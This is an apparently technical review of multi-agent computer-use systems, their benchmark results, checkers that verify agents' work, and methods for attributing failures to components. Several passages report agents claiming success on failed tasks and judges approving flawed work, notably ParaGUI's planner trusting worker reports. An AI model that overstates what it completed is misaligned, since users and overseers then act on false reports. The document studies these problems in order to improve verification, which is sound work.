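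The time limit may also have affected results on Odysseys. Koh and colleagues capped runs at three hours, and the single agent's median run already took 162 minutes. If the cap applied to the single agent too, it may have failed some tasks because it ran out of time.

A later test makes the Odysseys result look much weaker. Zhang and colleagues ran the same Qwen model on the same benchmark, and the single agent scored 24.0% instead of 8.5%, with half as many steps allowed. MACU scored 28.5%, so its gain shrank from 25.5 points to 4.5. The settings differed in several ways, including a newer Opus manager and a limit of five revisions instead of ten, and the live websites may have changed. Still, most of the original gain seems to come from an unusually low baseline. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their Qwen agent scored below its developer's published figures.

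### What the ablations can support

Koh and colleagues ran most of their ablations on 36 OSWorld tasks, so each task accounts for 2.8 percentage points of the score. The subagents used Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, and the manager was Opus 4.6 except when they were testing other managers.

The revision budget had the largest effect. The score was 25.0% with no planning and 27.8% when the manager drew a graph but couldn't revise it, a difference of one task. It rose to 47.2% with a budget of five revisions and 58.3% with a budget of ten. The manager's revisions in response to what had happened helped much more than its initial division of the task.

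The size of the gain also depended on the manager. The small worker's score rose from 25.0% to 33.3% with GPT-5.4 mini as manager, to 41.7% with Qwen3.6-27B, and to 52.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three managers are more capable than the worker, so some of the gain may come from their better ideas about how to do the task.

The researchers also compared MACU with a single agent that could try each task up to eight times and stopped as soon as it passed the official scoring script. MACU did better with the same number of actions, up to about 200, even though it had no access to the script. So informed retries were more useful than repeated fresh starts. But the single agent got no advice from Opus between attempts, so the test doesn't show that several subagents are necessary.

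These results probably overstate the benefit. With Qwen3.6-27B as the worker, MACU gained 19.5 points on the 36 tasks (from 47.2% to 66.7%) but only 4.7 points on the full benchmark.

### Time saved and lost

Running subagents in parallel saves time only when their work overlaps. Yu and colleagues measure the overlap by counting steps. If worker k takes s_{r,k} steps in round r, then:

L_total = Σ_r Σ_k s_{r,k}  L_parallel = Σ_r max_k s_{r,k}  P = L_total / L_parallel

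L_total is the number of steps taken by all workers. L_parallel adds up only the slowest worker's steps in each round, because the next round can't start until that worker finishes. Suppose five restaurant lookups take 8, 10, 9, 7 and 20 steps, and the spreadsheet then takes 15. The total is 69 steps, but the user waits for only 20 + 15 = 35, so P is 69/35, or about 2. Five workers cut the wait by only about half because one lookup was slow and the spreadsheet had to come last.

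ParaGUI's average was similar, at 2.13 with up to five workers. It reached 2.78 on web searches and fell to 1.09 on tasks whose steps all depended on one another. The measure also excludes the time spent on planner calls. In MACU, those calls helped raise the median time on Online-Mind2Web from 18.5 to 33.6 minutes, since most tasks there had little to run in parallel. On Odysseys, the median fell from 162 to 110 minutes.

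More workers seem to shorten runs without improving accuracy much. On ParaGUI's set of 51 tasks, one worker under the planner scored 41.2%, while three and five workers both scored 39.2%. The longest chain of steps fell from 60.5 to 33.3. On the easy Odysseys tasks, going from one MACU subagent at a time to four cut the median time from 25.4 to 7.9 minutes, excluding time spent waiting for the models. Success rose from 53.3% to 60.4%, a difference of about three tasks.

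### Later tests with other workers

Zhang and colleagues designed their own system this way because machines can't be merged. One chain of subtasks, the spine, keeps the live desktop from start to finish, and each subtask on it starts from a clone of the previous machine. All other subtasks are branches, which run on disposable machines and return only text or files. For the Iceland trip, the route map goes on the spine because it is hard to rebuild, while a branch can look up campgrounds and return their links. A branch's unsaved work is lost when its machine is discarded, so the harness reminds workers to save their results as they approach their step limit.

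The researchers compared this system with MACU and a single agent on Odysseys, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the manager in both divided systems.

| Worker | Single agent | MACU | Spine-Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.0% | 28.5% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42.0% | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 55.0% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

MACU made the strongest worker slightly worse and cost nearly five times as much as using that worker alone ($5.75 per task against $1.20). Spine-Branch improved all three workers, at $2.87 per task with Qwen3.7-Plus. Some of the improvement comes from using a stronger model as the manager. On 45 tasks, GPT-5.4 mini solved 20 alone, 25 when it was also the manager, and 31 when Opus was the manager. With GPT-5.4 mini as its manager, Qwen3.7-Plus solved only one more task than it did alone.

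Little of the benefit came from parallel work. On the same 45 tasks, Qwen3.7-Plus solved 28 alone and 33 in the full system. A spine-only version, in which subagents worked one after another on the same desktop, solved 32. Dividing a long job into stages with fresh histories seems to have helped, although the spine-only version also took almost three times as many actions as the single agent.

ParaGUI supports the same conclusion. On its 51 tasks, Seed-1.8 solved 17.6% alone and 39.2% when it served as both planner and workers, so the improvement didn't require a stronger planner. Working alone, Seed-1.8 often stopped early with a confident wrong answer. A planner that sends it back to work may be correcting a fault that other models have to a lesser degree.

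None of these tests used one of the strongest current models as the worker. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on a large programming task, and found that the better system depended on whether the two were compared at equal time or equal cost. After four hours, the system with subagents had scored 85.4 and the single agent 73.0. At equal cost, the single agent finished 6.7 points ahead.

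### One acting agent with helpers

If much of the benefit comes from managing a long history, a system might get it without giving subagents separate desktops. *OS-SYMPHONY* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. One model, the Orchestrator, chooses every action on a single desktop and receives only the most recent turns. A memory agent summarises each step, keeps screenshots of important moments and alerts the Orchestrator when the run goes off track. Other helpers write code, find coordinates and search the web for tutorials. The search helper has its own browser but returns only written steps, so the system doesn't have to merge a second desktop.

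With GPT-5, OS-Symphony scored 65.8% on OSWorld, against 62.6% for Agent S3 with the same model and step limit. MACU scored lower on OSWorld but used a much weaker worker, so its score doesn't show whether its design is better or worse.

In ablations with GPT-5 mini, the full system scored 58.1%, and removing the memory agent lowered this to 54.4%. The drop was larger on tasks that span several applications, from 47.4% to 39.2%. Keeping the memory agent but showing it only the latest turns gave 54.0%, no better than removing it. The gain therefore seems to depend on keeping selected older screenshots, the kind of information that MACU's handoffs tend to lose.

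The memory agent also has drawbacks. It raised token use from 535,000 to 900,000 per task. It sometimes missed small visual details, such as highlighted text, and reported errors that hadn't happened. The system did better without it on some visually complex tasks. OS-Symphony also gives up parallel work, and Yang, Jin and colleagues say it runs tens of times slower than a person.

### Which tasks to split

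MACU's results fit Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help on work with separable parts. On WebTailBench-v2, MACU with the Opus manager raised success on price comparisons from 3.7% to 33.9% and on flight searches from 14.0% to 34.0%. Searching each shop or airline site takes many steps, but the result is a few words or numbers that are easy to pass on. A subagent can also fail on one site without affecting the work on the others.

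Long tasks don't necessarily have such parts. Zhang and colleagues tried Spine-Branch on 65 OSWorld 2.0 tasks for which the manager had proposed at least one branch, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the worker. The single agent averaged 22% partial success and the divided system 16%. The divided system ran out of time on 21 tasks, and on the other 44 the two did equally well. Some branches did trivial jobs, such as reading a PDF in only a few steps.

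The researchers then kept only the 19 tasks, about 18% of the benchmark, with independent parts that were large enough to justify a subagent. On those, the divided system averaged 17% and the single agent 12%. The divided system fully completed one task, and the single agent completed none. This is weak evidence for the rule, but it suggests that a manager shouldn't split a task just because it can.

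A builder can check for a few signs before trying this design:

| Splitting looks promising when | A single loop looks better when |
|---|---|
| Each part takes many steps and needs nothing from the others | Each step depends on the one before |
| Each result fits in a short text, a link or a file | The next action depends on what was just on screen, as in image editing |
| One subagent can make all the changes to a shared document or account | Several subagents would have to edit the same document or account |
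| At most one live desktop has to survive to the end | The result combines logins or open windows from several machines |
| The user needs the result sooner and will pay for extra model calls | Cost matters more than waiting time |

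## Checking that the work was done

ParaGUI often reported success on tasks it had failed because its planner relied on the workers' reports. A single loop has a similar weakness when the same model does the work and decides whether it is finished. A separate checker might help in either case, but a builder has to choose who or what does the checking, what information the checker receives and when it runs.

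Having the acting model check its own work costs the least, but its history contains the reasoning that led to any mistake. A fresh instance of the same model starts without that history, and a different model may have different weaknesses. A program returns the same result every time for the same input, but it checks only the conditions that somebody has written down.

The checker can use the agent's own account of what it did, screenshots or the program state. The agent's account is the quickest to read but the least reliable. Screenshots often don't show whether a file on disk changed, and the program state contains little information about how a page looks.

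Only a check before an action can stop a payment to the wrong account. A check after each subtask can keep an early error from spoiling later work. A single check at the end adds the least overhead.

VLAA-GUI, Han and colleagues' framework, combines these options. Its agent reviews the planner's list of visible conditions at every step. The judge, a separate call to the same model, runs only when the agent reports that it has finished. In the test on *CoAct-1*, the planner and judge alone added 3.78 points, or about two tasks, and the loop breaker and search helper each added less than one point. For conditions that the screen can't show, the agent has to rely on an indirect sign, such as a message that the file was saved.

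### StateAct's finish gate

*StateAct* checks the program state instead. When its main agent declares a task finished, the harness starts a new model instance called the finish gate. The gate receives the user's request word for word and can access the machine through a shell, file reads and page structure. The harness withholds the agent's history, plan and reasons for stopping. It also disables the file editor so that the gate judges the work without repairing it.

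The gate must find the file or database the request names and reject evidence that appears only in a side file the agent created. If it finds a gap, it describes the gap and sends the main agent back to work, up to three times.

In one example, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy in the Downloads folder held all 14, but the calendar's own store held only eight, so the gate rejected the work. In another task, the gate worked out the status of 40 sales leads from the original sources and found that the agent had taken one status from an out-of-date record. The agent corrected it from a newer email, and the second check passed.

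The table compares the gate's final verdicts on OSWorld 2.0 with the benchmark's own scoring.

| Final verdict | Fully correct | Not fully correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 28 | 68 | 96 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Agent never declared the task finished | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 79 | 108 |

The gate passed 28 of the 29 successes, and eight of its nine rejections were correct. But it caught only 8 of the 76 faulty results. A pass was therefore almost no evidence that a task had been done correctly. About 29% of passed tasks were fully correct, compared with 28% of all tasks that reached the gate.

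Final verdicts understate how many faults the gate detected, because they leave out those the agent fixed after a rejection. The gate rejected work on 28 tasks, and six of those ended in success. If the rejected work was faulty in all 28, the gate detected a problem in about a third of the faulty attempts (28 of 82). In at least 14 tasks, it rejected the work and then passed a later version that was still wrong.

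Without the gate, binary success fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a loss of four tasks, and partial success fell from 61.6% to 57.5%. Changes to delegation that rarely took effect moved partial success by about as much, so this drop could be noise. The six successful retries are better evidence and suggest a benefit of roughly the same size.

### Why an independent checker repeats the mistake

*StateAct* distinguishes structural faults, such as a missing file or an unsaved edit, from wrong values. The gate is meant to catch structural faults, but it didn't do so reliably. It rejected eight tasks and passed 14 with faults that a structural check could have caught. Most of its other wrong approvals involved values or reasoning.

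Suppose an invoice shows a subtotal in bold above a fainter total that includes tax, and the agent copies the subtotal into the March row. The gate opens the invoice, also takes the bold figure for the total, finds the same number in the spreadsheet and passes the work. *StateAct* calls this a common-mode failure. The gate is independent of the agent's account, but it reads the same source in the same way. Its chance of catching an error is:

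catch rate = 1 − P(the checker makes the same mistake, given that the agent made it)

If a model misread one invoice in ten at random, having it read each invoice again would catch 90% of its errors. A second reading would catch none of them if the model always misread one of ten equally common layouts and read the rest correctly, even though its overall error rate would be the same.

A checker is more likely to catch an error when it reads something the agent did not use. That is probably how the gate caught the out-of-date sales lead, which was a wrong value rather than a structural fault. Such evidence seems to be common. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, and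 in 60 of those no agent acted on it. The study covered only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence to recover.

A different problem is agreement bias, the term *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses for a tendency of model judges to approve flawed work. Andrade and colleagues left the agent's written reasoning out of the judges' input and used judges from other model families, but the judges still approved too much. *StateAct* describes the bias more narrowly, as a judge being swayed by the agent's own story, which is why the gate never receives that story.

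Models judging about 1,300 browser and desktop runs flagged between 34% (Gemini 2.5 Lite) and 78% (GPT-5 with reasoning) of the failed ones. Taking a majority vote among several verdicts from the same judge didn't help, because most of the verdicts agreed with each other.

Their remedy is to have the judge describe what successful work would look like before it sees the run, using only the request and the opening screenshot. On OSWorld, this raised the share of failures that one judge flagged from 63% to 81%, but the share of successful runs it approved fell from 97% to 92%. When a judge supervised an agent during OSWorld tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 22% to 24% with the ordinary judge and to 27% with the remedy.

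This probably wouldn't help with the misread invoice, because a judge could correctly state that the March row must contain the invoice total and still mistake the bold figure for the total.

### What one retry is worth

The value of a checker depends on what happens after a rejection. Let p be the share of first attempts that succeed, f the share of good work that the checker wrongly rejects, c the share of failures it catches and r the share of retries that succeed. With one retry and no second check, the final success rate is:

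S = p(1 − f) + r[pf + (1 − p)c]

Suppose 60% of first attempts succeed, the checker wrongly rejects 5% of good work and half of all retries succeed. A checker that catches 10% of failures gives:

S = 0.57 + 0.5 × (0.03 + 0.04) = 60.5%

One that catches 80% gives:

S = 0.57 + 0.5 × (0.03 + 0.32) = 74.5%

The weak checker raises the success rate by half a percentage point. If it caught fewer than 7.5% of failures, needless retries would lose more successes than useful retries added. Even a perfect checker would raise the rate to only 80%, because half of the retries fail.

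The quality of the retry matters as much as the quality of the check. Only 21% of the tasks that *StateAct* sent back ended in success. If 20% of retries succeed, the strong checker in the example gives an overall success rate of 64%. The weak one gives 58.4%, which is worse than no checking. The formula also doesn't account for the damage that a retry can do, such as placing a duplicate order.

### How often computer-use judges are wrong

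Several 2026 studies measured how often such judges approve failures and reject good work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks. It writes its criteria from the request alone, because a model that writes and scores criteria in one call tends to fit them to what the agent did. It then rates how relevant every screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. In a separate pass, it looks for effects that nobody requested, such as a warranty added to a purchase.

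*VeriCUA* inspects the machine's files, databases, settings and screen after the run. It treats the agent's completion message only as a claim to investigate. It can confirm a requirement from one piece of lasting evidence, such as a saved file, but needs two separate findings to declare it unmet. If it has neither, it can abstain.

The table applies the retry formula to their error rates, still assuming that 60% of first attempts and half of retries succeed. The test sets differ in difficulty, so only rows from the same set are directly comparable. WebVoyager is a set of web tasks that comes with its own judge.

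| Checker | Test set | Failures approved | Good work rejected | Success after one retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StateAct*'s finish gate | OSWorld 2.0 | 89% | 3% | 61% |
| Screenshot judge, single call | OSWorld | 28% | 25% | 67% |
| Checking script written by a model | OSWorld | 26% | 22% | 68% |
| *VeriCUA* | OSWorld | 14% | 29% | 69% |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o | 140 web runs | 45% | 24% | 64% |
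| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 | 140 web runs | 10% | 44% | 65% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 140 web runs | 1% | 32% | 70% |

The strict checkers help less than their low approval rate for failed runs would suggest, because they also send back so many correct runs. But their approvals are more trustworthy. In this example, 99% of the runs that the Universal Verifier approved on the first check would be correct, compared with 62% for the finish gate. That difference matters when a person acts on the verdict without checking the run.

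Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design, not to a better model. But upgrading WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut the share of failures it approved from 45% to 10%, closing most of the gap to the Universal Verifier's 1%. The upgrade also made the judge reject much more good work, whereas the Universal Verifier's design reduced both errors. The 1% is probably optimistic, because they developed the verifier against the same 140 runs used to measure it. On 106 other runs, labelled by outside annotators, it approved 8% of failures.

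*VeriCUA*'s 29% in the table includes runs on which it abstained. It reached a verdict on 78% of the OSWorld runs, and 88.7% of those verdicts were right. A builder could send the other 22% of runs to a person instead of triggering a retry. Its lead was larger on scientific software, where it approved 5.4% of failures and the model-written scripts approved 21.7%. Those scripts often looked for data in the wrong place because the model had written them without first inspecting the application. The reference labels came from the benchmarks' own scoring scripts, which also make mistakes.

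Inspecting the machine for every requirement is slow, so the checker in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, which are the quickest evidence to examine. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, which may contain the original error. If that evidence isn't enough, the checker looks at earlier screenshots, and it runs commands or operates the screen itself only as a last resort.

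They argue that checking is often easier than doing. Buying a book takes many steps, but confirming the purchase only requires looking at the order page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of OSWorld tasks as the agent and scored 83.1% as the checker. The comparison makes checking look easier than it is, because a verdict has only two possible values and a guess would often be right.

A checker that can click may change what it is checking. Cui and colleagues restrict their checker to reading when they run several checks on one machine. *VeriCUA* always limits its checker to a fixed list of read-only commands, and it compares the relevant files before and after the check to detect any changes.

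### Programs written for each application

A program that reads exact values avoids many of these errors. For *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write a checking program for each of 33 desktop applications. Each program has about 18 commands that return facts such as the contents of a spreadsheet cell or the browser's bookmarks, and each task combines about seven checks.

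On 120 completed runs, the programs agreed with human reviewers 113 times and a model judge agreed 95 times. The judge tended to miss mistakes that are tiny on screen. For example, two values typed into one spreadsheet cell can look much like two values in neighbouring cells.

The programs needed debugging first. Wei and colleagues ran 450 easy tasks and compared the programs' verdicts with a model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong on 76 of those. An automatic repair loop fixed 68, which raised the programs' agreement with the human reviewers from 85.2% to 94.1%. This method finds only errors on which the program and the model disagree, so it would miss a mistake that both make.

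Some requirements are hard to express in code. A program can check that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but it may not be able to check whether the arrow visibly joins them. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks for reasons like this.

A larger obstacle in everyday use is that somebody has to supply the right answer. In *OpenComputer*, one pipeline creates the task, its files and its checks, so the expected values are available from the start. A user with a new request doesn't provide them. A checking program can reuse the command that reads a spreadsheet cell, but it still needs to be given the number that should be there. Checking programs therefore suit recurring work, where a builder can write a rule once, for example that the March figure must equal the total field in the invoice data.

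A model can also write the checks for a new request. *Veritas* (2026) has a model do this and ranks the evidence in a fixed order. If the machine's state can settle a requirement, it overrides anything in the agent's dialogue. The checker skips requirements that the available evidence can't settle. Builders who skip requirements this way should list them in the result, or a pass will appear to cover them.

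### Choosing among complete runs

A judge can also compare several attempts and pick the best without deciding whether any one is fully correct. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran Agent S3 ten times on each OSWorld task. For every step, a model received the screenshots from before and after the action and wrote down what had changed. A judge then read the accounts of all ten runs side by side and chose one run.

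With GPT-5, this raised the score from an average of 62.6% for single runs to 69.9%. Five runs from GPT-5 and five from Claude Opus 4.5 gave 72.6%.

The judge's choice among the ten runs matters only when some succeed and others fail, which happened on 159 tasks. The judge picked a successful run on 78.4% of them, compared with about 62% for a random pick. At least one run succeeded on nearly 80% of all tasks, so the judge captured less than half of the possible gain. Human reviewers put its accuracy on the 159 tasks at 92.8%, but this is an upper estimate because they re-examined only the picks that the scoring script had marked as wrong.

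Comparing runs seems to be easier for a judge than scoring each one separately. With GPT-5 Mini, single runs averaged 49.8%. Rating each of the ten runs separately and picking the highest-rated one reached only 50.4%, while comparing runs side by side reached 60.2%. The written accounts explain some of that gap, since comparing runs from screenshots alone reached 56.0%.

Reviewers confirmed that 12 of the judge's picks were wrong. In eight cases, an account contained an error, such as a missed minus sign. In the other four, the agent had changed a file through code, failed to notice the change, and then overwritten it by hand. The judge picked these runs over ones that did the whole job in a single script, apparently because more screen activity produced a fuller account.

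Even a perfect judge can't choose a correct run if every run misreads the invoice. Ten runs cost about $7.20 per task instead of $0.72, plus only three cents for the final comparison. Each run also needs its own copy of the machine in its starting state, and shared online accounts cause the same problems as they do for parallel subagents.

### What splitting adds to checking, and what it can't

Dividing a task gives the checker smaller claims to verify. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) breaks a result into single claims, each with a pointer to its source. One claim might be that the savings goal stored for a house fund is $20,000. Code compares exact claims like this with the stored value. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call, which receives only the claim and the cited content. The system rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve.

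*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies a similar approach to command-line tasks. It divides the checking among six model roles and produces a record that others can inspect and rerun. In one case, the benchmark had rewarded a program that violated the task's stated acceptance condition, and the record included a test that demonstrated the fault.

Smaller claims are easier to judge, but a task may contain many of them. In *OpenComputer*, the programs agreed with people on 97.3% of individual checks, and the model judge agreed with them on 92.2%. If errors were independent, the programs would agree with people on all seven checks in a typical task 83% of the time, and the judge would do so 57% of the time. Actual agreement on whole tasks was higher, at 94% and 79%, partly because one wrong check doesn't alter the verdict on a task that fails anyway.

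A separate checker is also more independent, in that its context contains none of the reasoning that produced the work. Neither benefit requires dividing the work, since a fresh instance can check a single agent's claims one by one. Dividing the work mainly allows checks to happen earlier, before later subtasks build on a mistake.

Checking every part of a task separately cannot guarantee that the combined result is correct. Suppose twelve subagents each report an invoice total and a checker confirms every one. If two of the invoices are an original and its corrected reissue, the sum for the year is still wrong because it counts both. Finding the duplicate requires a check that looks at all twelve invoices together.

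The manager can also pass the wrong request to the workers. In ten of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, it gave them a garbled or substituted task, and in several of these a verifier then approved a solution to the wrong task. The final checker therefore needs the user's original words and the assembled result, not the manager's restatement and a list of subtasks that passed. *StateAct*'s gate uses the original request and the finished files, so that part of its design is worth copying despite the gate's low catch rate.

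## Finding which component caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying which component caused a task to fail, and at which step. For example, when a manager garbles a request and a checker approves the resulting work, an engineer has to decide which of the two to repair. Attribution is more specific than sorting failures by kind, since a "planning error" could be the manager's or a subagent's. It is also separate from legal responsibility.

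### Two definitions of the decisive step

Most researchers look for one decisive step in each failed run, but their definitions of that step vary. One definition is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. When several errors combine and no single correction would be enough, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

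Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a no-return definition instead, in which the decisive step t* is the earliest one after which failure is inevitable:

t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

Under this definition, an early mistake isn't decisive if a later component had the job of catching it, and the blame falls on the component that missed it.

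Suppose a user asks an agent to enter the amount paid on an invoice, including tax, in the March row. The planner tells a subagent to "copy the invoice total into the March row." The invoice shows "Total: 1,000" and, further down, "Total with tax: 1,200." The subagent enters 1,000. The checker, which has the planner's instruction but not the user's request, finds 1,000 next to the word "Total" and approves the entry.

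| Way of judging the run | Component blamed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue definition | Planner | Adding "with tax" to the instruction is the earliest correction that would have led to 1,200 |
| No-return definition | Checker | The system could still have fixed the figure until the checker passed it |
| A reader who expects subagents to ask about unclear instructions | Subagent | Both totals were on the page, and it didn't ask which one to use |

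If the builder removed the checker, the no-return definition would assign the failure to the subagent, although neither the subagent nor the planner would have changed. Failure counts per component under this definition are therefore a poor way to compare two architectures. Taken literally, the definition also means that few steps before the end of a run count as decisive, because a later step can usually undo a mistake unless it was something irreversible, like a payment. In practice, the people who label runs have to decide which component should have repaired the mistake.

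Other researchers use different rules. Under the instructions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the judge model should favour the first step at which the agent had enough information to act correctly but didn't, and use recoverability only to break ties. That rule would probably blame the planner, which had the user's words about tax. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed instead of choosing one.

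The step identified as the cause of a failure can change in real runs too. Wang and colleagues examined a run in which three agents had to find a missing character in a program. A web agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language at step 8, the manager passed them on unchecked at step 9, and an assistant made up an answer from them at step 12. The method in *DCFA* first pointed to step 9, then settled on step 12 because correcting that step seemed to help most. A language model estimated the effect of each correction, and nobody reran the system to confirm the estimates.

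Experts also disagree when they read the same log. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 56.1% were marked by only one expert and 16.2% by all three. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement may be about how strict to be. Screen recordings can be ambiguous as well. *JarvisGUI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that moves to a second device before a file has finished uploading. The agent may have forgotten the file's destination, clicked the wrong element or misread the progress message, and its actions would look the same in each case.

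### Kinds of multi-agent failure

MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025, gives engineers shared names for these failures, which it divides into 14 modes in three groups. Design failures include a component ignoring its role and not recognising when to stop. Coordination failures include withholding information and failing to ask for clarification. Verification failures include stopping too early and approving incorrect work. In the invoice example, the subagent failed to ask for clarification and the checker approved incorrect work.

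*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that, across the more than 1,600 runs in MAST, coordination and design faults did as much harm as errors by individual models. A team that only upgrades its models may therefore leave many failures unfixed.

A MAST label describes a whole run and doesn't identify the step that caused the failure. The labelled fault may not even be the cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that verification failures were also common in MAST's successful runs. Counting each fault in both successful and failed runs would show whether it is more common when the task fails.

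### How often models find the right step

Reading logs by hand is slow (experts working for In and colleagues took about 31 minutes per long log), so researchers have tried using language models instead. The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark with 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites its headline results of 53.5% accuracy in naming the component and 14.2% in naming the step, with some methods doing worse than random guessing. Naming the component is easier partly because a system may have only three or four components.

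Chen and colleagues suspected that incomplete logs make failures harder to attribute. The Who&When benchmark records what each agent wrote but not the full input it received, and they judged that at least 21% of its failures could not be reliably attributed for this reason. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with complete inputs, tool results and system settings. It also lets a debugging agent replay a run up to a suspected step, change that step's input to avoid the error, and observe the next three steps.

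In Wang and colleagues' method, which requires no training, a model lists possible errors, draws a graph of which steps depended on which, and estimates how much each correction would help. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small model for the task on TracerTraj, a collection of runs that an automated pipeline had labelled. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by asking them directly which step was at fault.

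The table compares the results. Short Who&When logs average about nine steps. Long ones average 29 or 52, depending on what counts as a step.

| Method | Test logs | Component correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results in 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | TraceElephant | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |
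| Chen and colleagues, full logs and replay | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| *DCFA* with GPT-5 | Who&When, short | Not given | 47.6% |
| *DCFA* with GPT-5 | Who&When, long | Not given | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Who&When, short | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Who&When, long | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| *ASCon* | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| *ASCon*, no further training | Who&When | 45.7% | 20.1% |
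| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with *ASCon*'s predictions | Who&When | 67.4% | 43.5% |

With the same model, GPT-4o, adding the missing inputs and settings to the logs nearly doubled the share of steps named correctly. Replay added only three percentage points, or about six runs.

Newer models have also caught up with the specialized methods. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as *DCFA* with GPT-5 on short logs and better on long ones. However, Zheng and colleagues appear to have used only 28 long logs, judging by their percentages, so each log accounts for 3.6 percentage points of the score.

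*ASCon*'s score fell from 63.3%, apparently the best result, to 20.1% on logs from a different source. The model had probably learned patterns specific to its training data, which came partly from planted errors. Its predictions still raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's step accuracy from 22.3% to 43.5%, perhaps because a ranked list of candidates is useful to a larger model even when the top one is usually wrong.

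The *DCFA* scores and the TraceElephant scores in the table are also higher than a builder could expect in practice, because the methods had access to the correct answer. Without it, step accuracy on TraceElephant's full logs fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

Early errors are the hardest to find. Many of TraceElephant's runs come from Magentic-One, in which a manager directs a fixed team of agents. The debugging model found the decisive step 52% of the time when it was in the last third of a Magentic-One run, but 8% of the time when it was in the first third. Most of the system's decisive steps came early, where the method was least accurate.

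Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models contain information about the failing step that is missing from their answers. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the failing step in 47.6% of short logs, while the best prompt found it in 14.3%. They conclude that the model contains more information about the failure than its answers show. The comparison favours the classifier, though, because only the classifier learned from labelled failures. Builders who use a model through a company's interface usually can't use this method, because they can't read the model's internal activity.

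In and colleagues object to scoring against a single correct step. They had each model diagnose a log three times, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and compared the ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long logs and random guessing scored 0.13. In and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. But a ranking can score well even if its top step isn't the decisive one, so their results don't show that models can find the decisive step.

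### Evidence from screen-based tasks

None of these benchmarks contains desktop tasks. The Magentic-One runs come closest because one of that system's agents browses the web. They account for 91 of TraceElephant's 220 failures, 169 of the 289 logs from In and colleagues, and at most 58 of the 184 in Who&When. But most of these tasks require a factual answer, so few of the failures involve a missed click or an unsaved file. Most of the other logs come from search, coding or mathematics.

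*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence, from 204 failed OSWorld runs by single-loop agents. Two annotators traced each failure to the earliest step that introduced a new error, and they chose the same step in 85.8% of cases. Agreement was much higher than on the multi-agent logs, but the annotators had to choose just one step. They may also have started from the same machine-written diagnosis, which would have made agreement more likely.

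The automatic debugger in *CUADebug* picks steps to inspect and compares the screenshots before and after each one. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found the exact step that caused the failure in 29.2% of 144 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came within two steps in 47.9%. A single pass through the record found the exact step in 20.8%. The debugger's accuracy on these desktop runs is close to the 30% on TraceElephant, although both tests used older models. Newer models would probably do better on desktop runs too, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test them. None of these studies includes failures from a desktop system with several components, such as *CoAct-1*.

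### What a split reveals and hides

When an agent is divided into components, an engineer can inspect each one and the written messages between them. In the invoice example, comparing the user's request with the planner's instruction shows at once that the words about tax are missing from the instruction. The engineer can also replace one component or rewrite one message, then run the system again to see whether the failure recurs.

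When an agent is split into several components, the cause of a failure may be spread over several histories. If a request for tax never reached a subagent, for example, nothing in the subagent's history looks wrong, and the engineer has to compare it with the sender's history to find the omission. This is harder when subagents work in parallel or change the same files. Splitting the agent also creates failures that a single loop can't have, because information can be lost or changed in the handoffs between components.

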